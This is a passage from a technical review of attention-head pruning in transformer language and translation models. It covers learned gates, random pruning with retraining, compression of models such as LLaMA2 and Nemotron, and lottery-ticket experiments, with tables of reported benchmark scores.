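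Another possibility is that the penalty and the noise disrupted training. *Layer-wise Pruning of Transformer Attention Heads for Efficient Language Modeling* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in language models pruned with similar gates. The number of open gates kept falling as long as the gates were trained, and the network became hard to fine-tune, so Shim, Choi and colleagues fixed the gates after 16,000 of 80,000 steps. They also raised λ gradually from zero, started each gate with an 88% chance of being open, and scaled up the output of the remaining heads, for example doubling it when half of a layer's heads were closed.

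At Shim and colleagues' highest λ, which removed 44% of the heads, perplexity rose from 23.24 to 24.85. Leaving out the last three measures added another 1.48, and leaving out the scaling alone added 1.25. These figures may exaggerate the problem for ordinary transformers, because each head in their models also contained vectors that replaced part of a feed-forward block.

No study has isolated the cause of the failure. A training problem seems more likely than a need for the missing heads, since other groups removed a similar share of heads on the same language pair. If so, a model's failure to recover from pruning is weak evidence that it needed those heads.

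### Gates in language models

Developers have since used trainable gates to shrink language models. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) traces this work from Louizos and colleagues to CoFi and Sheared-LLaMA, two pruning methods from 2022 and 2023. CoFi puts gates on heads, on the width of the network and of its feed-forward blocks, and on entire blocks. Sheared-LLaMA builds on CoFi and sets the final model's shape in advance. Because these methods can remove many parts at once while the rest keeps training, the fact that a head survives is even weaker evidence of its role in the original model.

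Recent studies that use gates to explain language models mostly freeze the model's weights. Nam and colleagues froze them in the experiments described under importance scores, and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses their pairs of gates to find heads that contribute to overconfident errors. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which a later section covers, also learns its gates with frozen weights. Because the weights are frozen, a remaining head can't learn a new role, although it can still act as a backup when other heads are missing.

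## Random pruning followed by retraining

Training the gates and weights together selects which heads to keep and also adapts the network to losing the others. Removing heads at random and then retraining tests how much the selection matters. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, did this with BERT and with 144-head translation models, the same size as those of Voita and colleagues. After removing heads, they trained the translation models for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and BERT for 10. They averaged each score for random pruning over three random selections of heads.

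### Random pruning of translation models

The translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of their heads removed.

| Heads removed | BLEU, English-Russian | BLEU, English-German | Change, English-Russian | Change, English-German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.09 | 27.95 | | |
| 25% | 29.59 | 28.19 | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| 50% | 29.38 | 28.02 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| 60% | 28.94 | 27.88 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
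| 75% | 28.22 | 27.49 | −0.87 | −0.46 |
| 81% | 27.97 | 26.80 | −1.12 | −1.15 |
| 87% | 27.47 | 26.92 | −1.62 | −1.03 |

In the last row, each of the 18 attention layers has one head left. Michel and colleagues lost 13.56 BLEU when they reduced just the last cross-attention layer to its best head without retraining. They used a different model and language pair, but most of the gap between the two results is probably due to retraining.

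It also made little difference which heads were randomly removed. Across three independent selections, the standard deviation was about 0.7% of the score, or 0.2 BLEU. When 60% of the heads are removed, each head has a 6% chance of being kept in all three selections, so nearly every head was missing from at least one of the three models. If the retrained network needed a particular head, the models missing it should have scored much lower than the others.

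### A possible problem with the baseline

Oddly, removing a quarter of the heads improved English-Russian translation by 0.50 BLEU. Budhraja and colleagues do not say whether they also trained the unpruned model for another 30 epochs. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from longer training, and the other rows of the table understate how much pruning hurts performance.

The model with 25% of its heads removed did get the extra training, so it can serve as a substitute baseline. Measured against that model, removing 60% of the heads lowered BLEU by 0.65, versus 0.15 against the unpruned model, and keeping one head per layer lowered it by 2.12, versus 1.62. These losses are still modest for a network missing most of its heads. The 25% model's gain over the unpruned model could also have other causes, such as the unpruned model scoring slightly low by chance.

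This is less of a concern for BERT, because even the unpruned model needs fine-tuning before it can do a task. Removing 10% of BERT's heads left its average accuracy almost unchanged.

### Does it matter where the heads are?

Voita and colleagues found that their gates tended to keep self-attention heads in the decoder's lower layers and cross-attention heads in its higher layers. Budhraja and colleagues tested whether these locations matter by training pairs of English-Russian models with equal numbers of heads. One model in each pair kept more heads in the lower self-attention layers and the higher cross-attention layers, and the other did the reverse. For example, with 75% of the heads removed, one model had three heads in each of the lower three self-attention layers and one in each of the upper three, and the other had these numbers swapped.

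The model that kept more heads in the supposedly important layers scored 0.13 to 0.21 BLEU higher in three of the five pairs, and 0.34 and 0.40 lower in the other two. This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters little after retraining. But the heads within each layer were chosen at random, so the experiment did not compare keeping the positional and syntactic heads with removing them. It therefore doesn't establish the weak link between importance and prunability claimed in the paper's title.

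Budhraja and colleagues also varied which of the three kinds of attention lost the most heads. Cutting decoder self-attention hardest gave the best score at three of the four pruning levels, and cutting cross-attention hardest was best at the other. Cutting encoder self-attention hardest was never best, although they report that each choice was best at least once. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. With 82% of the heads removed, however, the model with only five cross-attention heads scored 26.95, compared with 27.83 for the model with only five decoder self-attention heads. The first model had five cross-attention heads for six decoder layers, so at least one layer could not attend to the source sentence.

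In BERT, removing half the heads at random lowered average accuracy from 89.9% to 89.0% across four tasks: MultiNLI, spotting duplicate questions, judging whether a sentence answers a question, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Removing 90% of the heads lowered the average to 82.9%. Budhraja and colleagues also removed half the heads by deleting all the attention in six of the twelve layers, which left only the feed-forward blocks in those six.

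| Heads removed from BERT | Average accuracy on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9 |
| Half of all heads, at random | 89.0 |
| All in odd-numbered layers | 88.7 |
| All in the top three and bottom three layers | 88.3 |
| All in even-numbered layers | 87.3 |
| All in the top six layers | 87.2 |
| All in the bottom six layers | 87.0 |
| All in the middle six layers | 86.4 |

The middle layers seem to matter most. When Budhraja and colleagues removed attention from two, four, six or eight layers, removing it from the middle was worse than splitting the removals between the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons. They also recommend against removing consecutive layers, but the evidence for that is weaker, because removing the even-numbered layers was no better than removing the top six.

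Finally, they checked whether particular heads made up for the missing ones by measuring how much each remaining head's query, key and value matrices changed during fine-tuning on MultiNLI. The average change differed by less than 10% between any two layers, and they conclude that the remaining heads share the compensation about equally. That conclusion doesn't follow, because fine-tuning changes the weights even when no head is missing, and a small change may do more to restore a lost function than a large one. The measurement also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which could have compensated too.

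### Random heads against selected heads

Budhraja and colleagues took some of their head counts from the English-Russian models of Voita and colleagues, so random selection can be compared with learned gates. Both groups trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs. Voita and colleagues list encoder self-attention heads first, then decoder self-attention, then cross-attention, while Budhraja and colleagues put cross-attention second. "12, 21, 25" therefore means 25 cross-attention heads in Voita and colleagues' paper and 21 in Budhraja and colleagues' paper. The totals and encoder counts match, but none of the models match exactly between the two papers.

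The table gives the change in BLEU relative to each group's own full model. It also includes random pruning with no fixed split between the kinds of attention, and models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models.

| Heads left | Counts as printed | Learned gates | Random, fixed split | Random, no fixed split | Trained from scratch |
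|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14, 31, 30 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.29 (72 heads) | −0.13 |
| 58 | 12, 21, 25 | −0.24 | −0.61 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| 36 | 8, 13, 15 | −0.54 | −1.14 | −0.87 | −1.04 |
| 26 | 5, 9, 12 | −0.70 | −1.85 | −1.12 (27 heads) | −1.19 |

How the heads were chosen made little difference when about half of them were left. With 36 or 26 heads, the models with learned gates lost less than half as much as randomly pruned models with a similar split. The gates' advantage was smaller when the random selection had no fixed split, and at 58 heads random pruning did slightly better. Perhaps a split that suits selected heads is a poor one for random heads because five encoder heads are enough only if they are well chosen.

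The size of learned selection's advantage is uncertain because the two groups used different code and batch sizes, and their full models scored 29.6 and 29.09. If Budhraja and colleagues trained their full model less than their pruned ones, random pruning lowered the score more than the table shows, and the advantage of learned selection is larger. A fair test would compare random and learned selection with the same code and amount of training.

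With the fixed split, randomly pruned models lost about as much performance as models trained from scratch, and more when only 26 heads were left. Keeping the old weights therefore gave a clear advantage after retraining only when the heads had been selected rather than chosen at random. This comparison slightly favors the models trained from scratch, because the gates had already determined how many heads each of their layers should have.

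Selection also seems to help BERT under heavy pruning. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell about 5.5 points when Li and colleagues kept 12 heads selected during training, and 8.6 points when Budhraja and colleagues kept about 14 random heads. But retraining made a bigger difference than selection. The random heads reached 75% accuracy after fine-tuning, while the best 12 heads Li and colleagues could find reached only 56% with frozen weights.

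### What retraining changes about the conclusion

Pruning a frozen model tests how much its current weights rely on the missing heads, while pruning with retraining tests whether the rest of the network can learn to do without them. For example, suppose only one head in a translation model finds the object of each verb. Removing it from the frozen model damages the translations, which shows that the model was using it. If the experimenter then retrains the model, another head may learn to find objects, and translation quality may recover. In that case, the network was able to learn to replace the head, even though the original model used it and had no duplicate or backup for it.

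How to interpret a good score also depends on the amount of retraining. A good score after a few steps suggests that the network needed only minor adjustments. After very long retraining, the old weights may hardly matter, and the experiment mostly shows how well a network of that shape can do the task.

| Design | Question it answers | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove heads, keep the other weights frozen | Does the trained network rely on these heads? | Whether they were idle, duplicated, backed up or not needed for the test |
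| Learn gates, keep the weights frozen | Does the trained network already contain a smaller set of heads that is enough? | Whether the intact network normally relies on that set |
| Remove random heads, then retrain | Can whatever remains learn the task? | What the removed heads did |
| Learn gates and weights together | How few heads are enough if training can select and adapt them? | Whether the remaining heads kept their old roles |
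| Train a network of the same shape from scratch | Does the task require weights from a larger model? | How the larger model does the task |

Experiments with retraining also need a control in which the full model gets the same extra training. Without it, the experimenter can't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of training for longer.

### Language models pruned and trained further

Developers also prune large language models and train them further, mainly to get a smaller model for less than it would cost to train one from scratch. They usually cut several dimensions together, including the widths of the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) pruned LLaMA2-7B to two smaller sizes. At NVIDIA, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) pruned Nemotron-4 15B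 to make the first Minitron models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) then applied a similar method to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B.

| Original model | Size after pruning | Heads per layer | Layers | Width of residual stream | Further training, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.7 billion | 32 → 20 | 32 | 4,096 → 2,560 | 50 billion |
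| LLaMA2-7B | 1.3 billion | 32 → 16 | 32 → 24 | 4,096 → 2,048 | 50 billion |
| Nemotron-4 15B | 8 billion | 48 | 32 | 6,144 → 4,096 | 94 billion |
| Nemotron-4 15B, by way of the 8-billion model | 4 billion | 48 → 24 | 32 | 6,144 → 3,072 | 94 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrower | 4.5 billion | 32 | 32 | 4,096 → 3,072 | 94 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fewer layers | 4.5 billion | 32 | 32 → 16 | 4,096 | 94 billion |
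| Mistral NeMo 12B | 8 billion | 32 | 40 | 5,120 → 4,096 | 380 billion |

The two models pruned from LLaMA2 kept 640 and 384 of its 1,024 heads. Four of the five NVIDIA models kept every head in their remaining layers.

Xia and colleagues used 0.4 billion tokens for pruning with learned gates. In a shorter test, perplexity was 10.29 immediately after pruning and 7.32 after training on another 4.4 billion tokens. The final models did not fully recover, averaging 56.7% and 51.0% on eleven tests compared with 64.6% for LLaMA2-7B, but they did better than several models of similar size trained from scratch on far more text.

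The pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model also recovered unevenly. Its loss was lower on code but higher on a large collection of web pages than Xia and colleagues had predicted for a LLaMA2 model of the same size. They therefore adjusted the training mix as the losses changed, which raised the share of those web pages from 15% to 49%.

Retraining used 94 billion tokens, compared with 8 trillion for the original training of Nemotron-4 15B, but that is enough for the remaining heads to learn new functions. Before retraining, Muralidharan and colleagues combined the removed heads with remaining ones to preserve some of what the removed heads had learned.

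The NVIDIA groups retrained by distillation, in which the pruned model is trained to match the original model's next-token probabilities. This makes recovery even weaker evidence that the removed parts were unnecessary, because the pruned model learns from the outputs of a model that still has all its heads. Muralidharan and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%. A model pruned to 4 billion parameters scored 24.6% after ordinary training on 150 billion tokens, and 37.8% after distillation on 100 billion tokens, which took the same amount of computation.

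### Does cutting heads cost more than cutting width or layers?

None of these studies gives results for cutting heads alone. Xia and colleagues set the number of heads by dividing the new width by 128, the size of each head, so heads and width always shrank together. Muralidharan and colleagues came closer by cutting Nemotron-4 15B to roughly 8 billion parameters in four ways and retraining each version on 1.8 billion tokens. The first two columns of numbers show how much the pruned model's predictions differ from the original's (by Kullback-Leibler divergence), and the last shows the loss on new text. Lower is better in all three.

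| Parts cut | Difference before retraining | Difference after retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Feed-forward blocks, heads and width | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| Feed-forward blocks, heads, width and layers | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |

Cutting only feed-forward blocks and heads did the least damage at first, but two other versions did better after retraining. The initial damage was a poor guide to which network would recover best. Removing whole layers was worst both before and after retraining, even though that version kept the most parameters (9.4 billion, compared with 7.7 billion for the version that cut feed-forward blocks, heads and width).

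These results suggest that spreading the cuts across the residual stream's width, heads, and feed-forward blocks is better than making them all in heads and feed-forward blocks. They don't show whether the heads or the feed-forward blocks caused the difference. Sreenivas and colleagues report that keeping all the heads and cutting the other widths gives better accuracy, but they don't publish numbers for that comparison.

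Cutting width also worked better than cutting layers in their two pruned versions of Llama 3.1. The narrower model kept all 1,024 heads and scored 41.2% on GSM8K, while the one with half the layers had 512 heads and scored 16.8%. The gap narrowed after both were trained to follow instructions, with scores of 79.8% and 71.1%. The second model also lost feed-forward blocks and computes in half as many steps, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the missing heads.

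Developers also have less to gain from cutting heads in some of these models, so they may keep every head even if the model could do without many of them. In Nemotron-4 15B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one head saves only its query and output matrices. Halving the heads while keeping the shared keys and values would remove about 10% of the weights in a layer, compared with about 39% for halving the feed-forward block.

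## Lottery-ticket experiments on attention heads

After pruning a network, developers usually retrain the remaining weights from their learned values. In a lottery-ticket experiment, researchers first reset those weights to the values they had earlier in training. The remaining heads lose what they learned alongside the pruned heads after that point, so the experiment tests whether they can learn the task on their own.

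The idea comes from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They propose that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They call it a winning ticket because its random starting weights happen to suit learning. Their procedure for finding one has four steps:

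1. Give the network random starting weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero. This defines a mask m, with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight deleted.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀ and train this subnetwork.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 and deleting a few weights each time finds smaller tickets than deleting them all at once.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask alone therefore doesn't explain the ticket's success.

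The procedure doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because researchers have to train the full network to find the ticket. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis holds broadly but that finding tickets before training is still impractical. It quotes Frankle as saying he no longer recommends lottery tickets as a research area.

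### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from BERT's pretrained weights, and only the small output layer added for each task starts out random. Researchers therefore reset the rest of the model to its pretrained weights. A winning ticket in BERT is a part of the model whose pretrained weights are a good enough starting point for learning a task, and its success depends little on lucky random initialization. Its heads were also pretrained together with the heads that were later pruned, and the reset keeps what they learned.

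Starting from pretrained weights makes tickets easier to find because pretraining takes the place of the early phase of training. According to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020), the procedure works in larger networks trained from scratch only if researchers reset the weights to a point early in training instead of to their random starting values.

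Results also depend on whether researchers remove single weights or whole heads. Each head in BERT has 4 × 768 × 64 weights, or nearly 197,000, and a mask over single weights can remove some of them without removing the head. In one such experiment on BERT, every part of the model lost roughly half of its weights. The resulting ticket shows that BERT can work with fewer weights, but not with fewer heads. Such differences make results hard to compare, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the field has no agreed experimental setting.

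### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, removed whole heads and feed-forward blocks from BERT. They fine-tuned the model on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding, using five random seeds per task to set the starting weights of the output layer.

They chose what to remove using Michel and colleagues' gradient score, which they extended to feed-forward blocks. At each step, they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring block, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They then removed only heads, and finally only blocks, under the same limit.

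When Prasanna and colleagues pruned both heads and feed-forward blocks, about 49% of the heads and 75% of the blocks survived. When they pruned only heads, 22% of the heads were enough to keep the performance loss within the permitted limit. They infer that a model with fewer feed-forward blocks has to rely more on its heads. But the limit could produce the same pattern by itself, because removing blocks uses up part of the permitted loss and leaves less for removing heads.

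They compared three subnetworks of equal size:

- the good subnetwork, made up of the components that survived pruning;
- a random subnetwork, drawn from the whole model;
- the bad subnetwork, made up of the components they had removed, plus randomly chosen survivors where there were too few of these.

They tested each subnetwork immediately after pruning, then reset it to the pretrained weights, fine-tuned it and tested it again. The table gives the results for seven tasks, as correlations for CoLA and STS-B and accuracies for the rest. The "guess" scores come from always giving the most common answer.

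| Task | Guess | Full model | Good, pruned | Good, retrained | Random, pruned | Random, retrained | Bad, pruned | Bad, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
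| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| RTE (inference, small) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Average of the seven | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

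Before retraining, the choice of components mattered a great deal, with good subnetworks scoring 0.24 higher on average than bad ones. Retraining reduced that gap to 0.06 and the gap between good and random subnetworks from 0.16 to 0.03. On QQP, a test of spotting duplicate questions, the retrained good, random and bad subnetworks scored 0.89, 0.88 and 0.82. Prasanna and colleagues consider the ninth task, WNLI, unreliable because its training and test data contain similar sentences with opposite answers.

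The retrained bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over all nine tasks. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, averaged 0.68 using word vectors from ELMo, an earlier pretrained model. Their scores differed more on individual tasks, with the bad subnetwork scoring higher on MNLI (0.80 versus 0.68) but lower on STS-B (0.60 versus 0.70). A BERT of the same size as the bad subnetworks that started from random weights averaged only 0.52, so the bad subnetworks must have gained a lot from their pretrained weights.

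Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the components they removed were not simply inactive, but for heads this conclusion is weaker than it looks. If nine of the twelve feed-forward blocks survive pruning, a bad subnetwork of the same size has to include six of those nine. Its heads could nearly all be rejected ones, but the surviving blocks may have supplied much of the useful pretraining. A better control would keep the pretrained blocks and give only the heads random starting weights.

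The title's claim that all tickets win is also too strong. On MRPC, the retrained random and bad subnetworks did no better on average than guessing. Some results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation above 0.2 for the random subnetworks on CoLA and MRPC, so differences of a few points on one task mean little. However, Prasanna and colleagues chose and tested the subnetworks on the same data, which favors the good ones.

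The choice of subnetwork mattered much more with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest individual weights instead of whole components. After retraining, the good, random and bad subnetworks scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.62 on MNLI, and 0.54, 0.16 and 0.02 on CoLA. The gap is probably larger because the bad mask deletes the largest weights in every head and so damages all of them, whereas removing whole heads leaves the remaining ones intact.

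### Which heads survived

The five seeds selected quite different heads. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two runs make the same decision about a head, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks. If half of the heads survive, Pₑ is 50%, so these kappas correspond to agreement on about 58% to 66% of the heads.

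In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, a Gradient article about the study, Rogers reports that about 70% of the heads survived with some seeds but not with others. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences between runs could decide which were pruned first. She suggests that either most components are redundant, or they do differ but the scores are too insensitive to detect it. Duplicated heads could replace one another among the survivors from run to run, as with Nam and colleagues' gates, but so could unrelated heads with similar scores.

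A few heads survived with all five seeds for a given task. Prasanna and colleagues call these heads super-survivors. They used a small image classifier to sort pictures of the heads' attention weights into five types. These included diagonal patterns, where a head attends to the previous or next token, and vertical ones, where it attends to punctuation and special markers. They thought only the irregular patterns could reflect interesting linguistic relations. Being a super-survivor had almost no correlation with having an irregular pattern (0.015, or 0.025 after adjusting for the size of the vectors each head reads).

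Rogers contrasts this with Voita and colleagues' finding that specialized heads survive longest. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as specialized, since Voita and colleagues include positional heads. For most tasks, 30% to 40% of the super-survivors' patterns were diagonal, which is much the same behaviour as that of positional heads, but Prasanna and colleagues did not count it as linguistic.

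They also built subnetworks from the super-survivors alone, including feed-forward blocks that survived with every seed. For most tasks, these subnetworks had only 10% to 26% of the model's weights. Before retraining, they were nearly useless, scoring 0.34 on MNLI, where guessing gives 0.35. The next table shows their scores after retraining, alongside those of random and bad subnetworks of the same size.

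| Task | Training examples | Guess | Super-survivors | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 400,000 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| CoLA | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| MRPC | 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
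| RTE | 2,700 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| WNLI | 706 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Prasanna and colleagues stress that random and bad subnetworks did nearly as well as the super-survivors on six of the nine tasks. On three of those six, MRPC, RTE and WNLI, even the super-survivors scored close to the level of guessing, so a worse subnetwork could not score much lower. The other three of the six have at least 67,000 training examples each. On CoLA and STS-B, which have 10,000 or fewer, the super-survivors learned the task and the other subnetworks mostly failed. This suggests that enough training data can make up for a poor choice of components, although on QNLI, which also has a large training set, the bad subnetwork barely beat guessing.

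### Single weights and transfer between tasks

Chen, Frankle and colleagues pruned only individual weights. They fine-tuned BERT, deleted the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their pretrained values and repeated the cycle. They found winning tickets for every task they tried, with 40% to 90% of the weights deleted.

Both the mask and the pretrained weights were necessary to match the full model's performance. On MNLI, with 70% of the weights deleted, the ticket scored 82.6% and the full model 82.4%. A random mask over the pretrained weights scored 67.5%, and the ticket's mask over random weights scored 61.0%. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer gave 70.1%, so their distribution helps somewhat even when they are in the wrong order.

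The researchers then tested whether a subnetwork found on one task also works for another. They deleted 70% of the weights for each of eleven tasks and counted a transfer as successful if the subnetwork did at least as well as one found on the new task itself. Subnetworks from only three tasks transferred to more than two others. When a loss of 2.5 percentage points was allowed, subnetworks from seven tasks transferred to at least half of the others. Tasks with more training data tended to produce subnetworks that transferred better, but similarity between tasks made no visible difference.

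The subnetwork found on BERT's original training task, filling in hidden words, transferred to all the other tasks. Chen, Frankle and colleagues call it universal, but it matches the full model only on some tasks. On SQuAD, a question-answering task, they found winning tickets only up to 40% deletion, so a subnetwork with 70% deleted can match other subnetworks but still perform worse than the full model.

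Prasanna and colleagues counted how many heads the good subnetworks for different tasks shared, but did not test transfer. The overlap was larger than expected by chance, but it did not depend on whether the tasks were of the same type. QQP and MRPC both involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, yet their subnetworks shared no more heads than those for QQP and MNLI.

### Removing heads early in training

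Behnke and Heafield failed to repeat Voita and colleagues' results with learned gates, but got much better results with lottery tickets. They pruned translation models early in training, before they converged. For Turkish-English, they trained a 144-head model for 12,000 batches and saved a checkpoint. They then trained it for another 8,000 batches, removed the eight heads with the least confident attention, reset the rest to the checkpoint and repeated the cycle.

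Late resetting means returning the weights to an early checkpoint instead of their random starting values. The short training loops save computation because the model doesn't have to converge before each pruning decision. After 13 rounds, pruning had removed 72% of the heads, and the fully trained model lost only 0.1 BLEU on average over three test sets. Two more rounds raised the share removed to 83% and the loss to 0.7 BLEU.

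Of the 40 heads left after 13 rounds, 23 were in the encoder, ten in cross-attention and seven in decoder self-attention, with six of those seven in the first layer. Voita and colleagues' English-Russian model with 36 heads had nearly the opposite distribution, with eight in the encoder, 15 in cross-attention and 13 in decoder self-attention. The languages and models differ, but so does the selection method, since learned gates respond to the translation loss and confidence does not. Both sets of heads work well despite their differences, which agrees with Budhraja and colleagues' finding that when they removed heads at random, it mattered little which ones they removed.

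For English-German, Behnke and Heafield trained a small model to imitate a larger one, then pruned heads only from its encoder, which had 48. They also trained models from new random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The table gives the change in BLEU relative to the unpruned model.

| Encoder heads removed | Lottery-ticket pruning | Same structure from scratch |
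|---|---|---|
| 56% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 63% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 69% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 75% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 81% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 88% | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The pruned models did better at every size, by 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU. Behnke and Heafield report that the gap widens as they remove more heads, but it peaks at 75% and then narrows. They attribute the advantage to lucky starting weights. However, they reset the pruned models to a checkpoint taken after 25,000 batches of training with all heads, and this early training could explain the gap on its own. The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with removing random heads on the same schedule, so it is unclear whether choosing heads by confidence helped.

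The method requires more training but makes translation faster. The English-German model needed 620,000 updates in total instead of 475,000. The Turkish-English model with 72% of its heads removed translated about 1.5 times as fast as the original.

### Tickets that need no training

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that performs well with its random starting weights. Researchers find one by choosing which weights to delete, without changing the values of the rest.

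This is possible because a large collection of random numbers has many subsets. To get a sum of 0.4 from the numbers 0.9, −0.7, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, one can keep 0.6 and −0.2 and delete the others. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so the best achievable error tends to shrink exponentially. Each entry in the product of two random matrices is a sum of many terms, and deleting weights selects among those terms. A single random matrix isn't enough, because each of its entries is one number that can only be kept or deleted.

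Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that attention heads already contain such products. The score between positions i and j is

qᵢ · kⱼ / √n = xᵢᵀ (W_Q W_Kᵀ / √n) xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and n is the number of entries in each query or key. The score depends only on the product of the two matrices, so pruning them together can make a random head approximate the scores of any target head. The value and output matrices also form a product, and the same argument applies to them.

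For a layer with H heads and input width d, the theorem guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − ε, if n is at least of the order of

d · log(H · d^(3/2) / ε)

The proof assumes uniformly distributed random weights, with a wider range for queries and keys than for values and outputs. It also assumes inputs of limited size and target matrices that never make a vector longer. The extension to a whole transformer leaves out the normalization layers.

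None of this implies that a trained model has unnecessary heads. The random layer has as many heads as the target, and the masks remove individual weights within those heads. The random heads must also be very wide, because their query width n must grow faster than the model's width d. In BERT, by contrast, each head's queries have only 64 entries and the model's width is 768. The theorem establishes only that a suitable mask exists, while ordinary training changes the weights and may arrive at a very different solution.

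In tests with a single artificial head, Otsuka and colleagues found that the error halved each time n increased by about 12. They also searched for strong tickets in randomly initialized GPT-2 models. Scaling the initial query and key weights up by a factor of about 2.8, as their theory suggests, brought the loss closer to that of trained models. The search uses backpropagation on training text, so these tickets are untrained only in the sense that their weights never change.

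### A few special heads, or almost any heads?

Prasanna and colleagues' results suggest that most sets of pretrained heads perform adequately after retraining. Two later studies found that the choice of heads still matters.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *EarlyBERT*, removed only heads, so the removal of feed-forward blocks can't explain their results. They trained gates together with BERT for a fifth of an epoch, removed the four heads with the smallest gates in each layer, then reset and fine-tuned the model. On six GLUE tasks, these models did about as well as the full model and beat models with four random heads removed from each layer by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

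Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021), in *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, pruned less heavily than Prasanna and colleagues had. They removed heads and feed-forward blocks with low gradient scores, reset the rest and fine-tuned it. With about 87% of the weights left, the average GLUE score was 0.9 points higher than the full model's. The gain was 3.3 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, but at most 0.4 on QQP, which has 364,000. Liang and colleagues think removing unneeded components reduces overfitting, which is a bigger problem when there are few examples. They chose among eight pruning levels using a tenth of the data they used to calculate these scores, so the gains may be slightly too high. The average gain on a separate test set was 0.8 points.

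These findings are compatible with Prasanna and colleagues' results. When at least half of the heads remain and training data is plentiful, almost any set of pretrained heads works well enough after retraining, and choosing them well adds perhaps one to three points. The choice matters much more when few components remain and training examples are scarce, as the super-survivors' results on CoLA and STS-B show, though feed-forward blocks may account for some of that difference.

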